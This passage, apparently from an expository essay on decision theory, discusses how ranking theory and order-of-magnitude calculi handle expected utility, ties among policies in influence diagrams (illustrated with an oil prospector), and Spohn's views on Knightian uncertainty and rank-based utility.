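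However, the coefficients that make this possible come from how finely someone has described the states, not from the agent's information, because the translation gives states of equal rank equal probability. Suppose an action gains 3 units in one state of rank 0 and loses 2 in the only other state of rank 0. With ε close to 0, its expected value is about 0.5. If we split the losing state in two by adding an irrelevant detail, each of the three states gets a probability of about 1/3, and the expected value falls to about −0.33. The agent then rejects an action that it would have chosen, although the situation has not changed. Ranks themselves do not depend on the description in this way. Bonet and Pearl recover the sums by assuming that states of equal rank are equally probable, an assumption that people who use ranks usually want to avoid.

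### An oil prospector with 128 equally good plans

When two options have the same order, the calculus gives no basis for choosing between them. *Order-of-Magnitude Influence Diagrams* (Marinescu and Wilson, 2012) shows how often this happens. An influence diagram is a belief network with added nodes for decisions and utilities, and the paper's version uses orders of magnitude instead of numbers.

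In one example, a prospector thinks that a site is dry with probability 0.5, contains some oil with probability 0.3, and contains a lot with probability 0.2. Drilling loses 70 at a dry site, gains 50 at a site with some oil, and gains 200 at a site with a lot. He can first pay 10 for a seismic test, whose result may be "closed" (a lot of oil is likely), "open" (some oil is likely) or "diffuse" (probably none). By exact calculation, his best plan is to pay for the test and drill unless the result is diffuse. This plan has an expected value of 42.75, compared with 20 for drilling without a test.

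At ε = 0.1, these two plans tie. The possible gain of 200 is of order 1/ε² and its probability has rank 0, so it determines the value of both plans. The published order for both is 1/ε, but the paper's rules for adding and multiplying give 1/ε². The test costs 10 and can prevent a loss of 70, but both amounts are only of order 1/ε, so they don't affect the comparison. At ε = 0.01, four plans tie. At ε = 0.001, every amount is of order 1 and every probability has rank 0, so all 128 plans tie, including paying for the test and then drilling only if the result is diffuse.

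Some of these ties occur because the calculus cannot compare the two values. At ε = 0.001, for example, drilling has an ambiguous value and walking away is worth exactly 0. A diagram can therefore have several best values. Marinescu and Wilson prove that a program never has to store more than two of them at any stage, because some random mixture of those two is at least as good as any other. The proof needs an ordering that does not change direction when the same amount is added to both sides, so they count a gain as better than an ambiguous value of the same order, and an ambiguous value as better than a loss of the same order. This also settles the choice about the factory's profit in favour of keeping the money. But by Wilson's own theorem, every preference they add is reversed by some compatible assignment.

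To measure how much value is lost by choosing arbitrarily among tied policies, Marinescu and Wilson generated random diagrams with five decisions, mostly extreme probabilities, and utilities from 1 to 100,000. They translated each diagram into orders of magnitude, drew 100 of the tied policies at random, and calculated the exact value of each. When all the utilities were positive and ε was 0.5, the median policy fell less than 10 per cent short of the best possible value. With ε at 0.05 or 0.005, the shortfall was much larger. The best policy in each sample was almost as good as the optimum for every ε, but identifying it requires the exact numbers.

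Diagrams that mixed gains and losses did far worse. Wilson and Marinescu (2020), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Influence Diagram Computation with Partially Ordered Preferences*, give the details for one diagram in which the best policy has an expected utility of about 569:

| ε | Average expected utility of 100 tied policies |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1,021 |
| 0.05 | −4,895 |
| 0.005 | −5,339 |

Someone who picked one of these policies at random would on average lose heavily on a problem where the best policy makes a profit. Ambiguous options can tie even when one is a large gain and another is a large loss. If the tied options are all gains of the same order, a tie can reasonably be taken to mean only that no option is better by a factor of 1/ε, which fits Pearl's interest in substantial improvements.

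Adopting an attitude to ambiguity breaks some ties, as Pearl suggested. Wilson and Marinescu describe a pessimistic version of the calculus, in which a gain and a loss of the same order add up to a loss, and an optimistic version, in which they add up to a gain. Both versions make any two values comparable. But for the prospector at ε = 0.001, the pessimistic version recommends neither testing nor drilling, and so gives up 42.75. The optimistic version recommends drilling but does not settle whether he should test first.

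One could also use orders of magnitude to discard the clearly bad policies and exact numbers to choose among the rest. The diagrams with positive utilities support this approach, since their best policies were nearly perfect. It would not save computing time, because Wilson and Marinescu report that solving a diagram takes almost as long with orders as with numbers. But it could save an expert some work if only a few of the numbers affect the remaining choice.

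### Uncertainty without known probabilities

Economists have discussed choices like the prospector's as cases of Knightian uncertainty, named after Frank Knight, whose 1921 book distinguished risk from uncertainty. In cases of risk, people know the objective probabilities or can estimate them from statistics. Knight argued that business decisions usually concern situations too unusual for statistics to help. In *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, Spohn (2017) thinks the real issue is whether anything other than probability can represent uncertainty, and does not see Knightian uncertainty as a special kind. Ranks can represent uncertainty, and in his view they also represent what a person believes, which other measures of uncertainty do not.

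He again rejects the view that ranks are simply orders of magnitude of probabilities, since he would not bet his life on most of his beliefs. Order-of-magnitude utilities partly answer this objection. If the loss of his life is of order 1/ε³ and the prize is of order 1, he can hold a belief of degree 1 and still refuse the bet, because the expected loss is of order ε × 1/ε³ = 1/ε². But this works only for stakes he treats as infinitely large. He would still have to bet finite stakes, such as his savings, at any finite odds.

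Giang and Shenoy's theory of choice does not use ε. *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs* (2013) adapts von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility by replacing the probabilities in their lotteries with ranks. For each outcome, the person finds an equally attractive lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The ranks in that lottery serve as the outcome's utility, so utilities and degrees of belief have the same scale.

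Spohn illustrates the theory with an academic who has a secure job and receives an exciting offer elsewhere. The new job will lead to tenure if she does well and to unemployment if she doesn't. Suppose she finds her present job as attractive as a gamble between tenure and unemployment whose outcome she has no opinion about. Then she should accept the offer if she believes she will succeed and decline it if she believes she will fail.

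Her employer then offers her a chance of promotion if she stays. Suppose she believes to degree 3 that she would be promoted, and finds promotion as attractive as a gamble in which she believes to degree 2 that she would get tenure in the new post. Staying is then worth the lower of these numbers, 2, so she should leave only if she believes to a degree above 2 that she would succeed elsewhere. If her confidence in the promotion rises from 3 to 10, staying is still worth 2, whereas in standard decision theory any increase in the probability of promotion makes staying more attractive. Spohn finds the rank-based advice plausible here but grants that it may look quite implausible in other cases, and adds that standard decision theory may have shaped our intuitions.

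Spohn's main complaint about this theory and other alternatives to expected utility is that nobody has developed them far enough to judge. Their inventors prove that certain preferences correspond to certain measures of uncertainty, then discuss at most a small example. Statisticians, planners and game theorists, meanwhile, have applied expected utility to complicated problems for decades. Spohn does not know, for instance, what would replace equilibria in which players choose their moves at random, since these depend on exact probabilities. He considers this a reason to work harder on decision theories for ranks, and thinks ranks are worth having as an account of belief even if that work fails.
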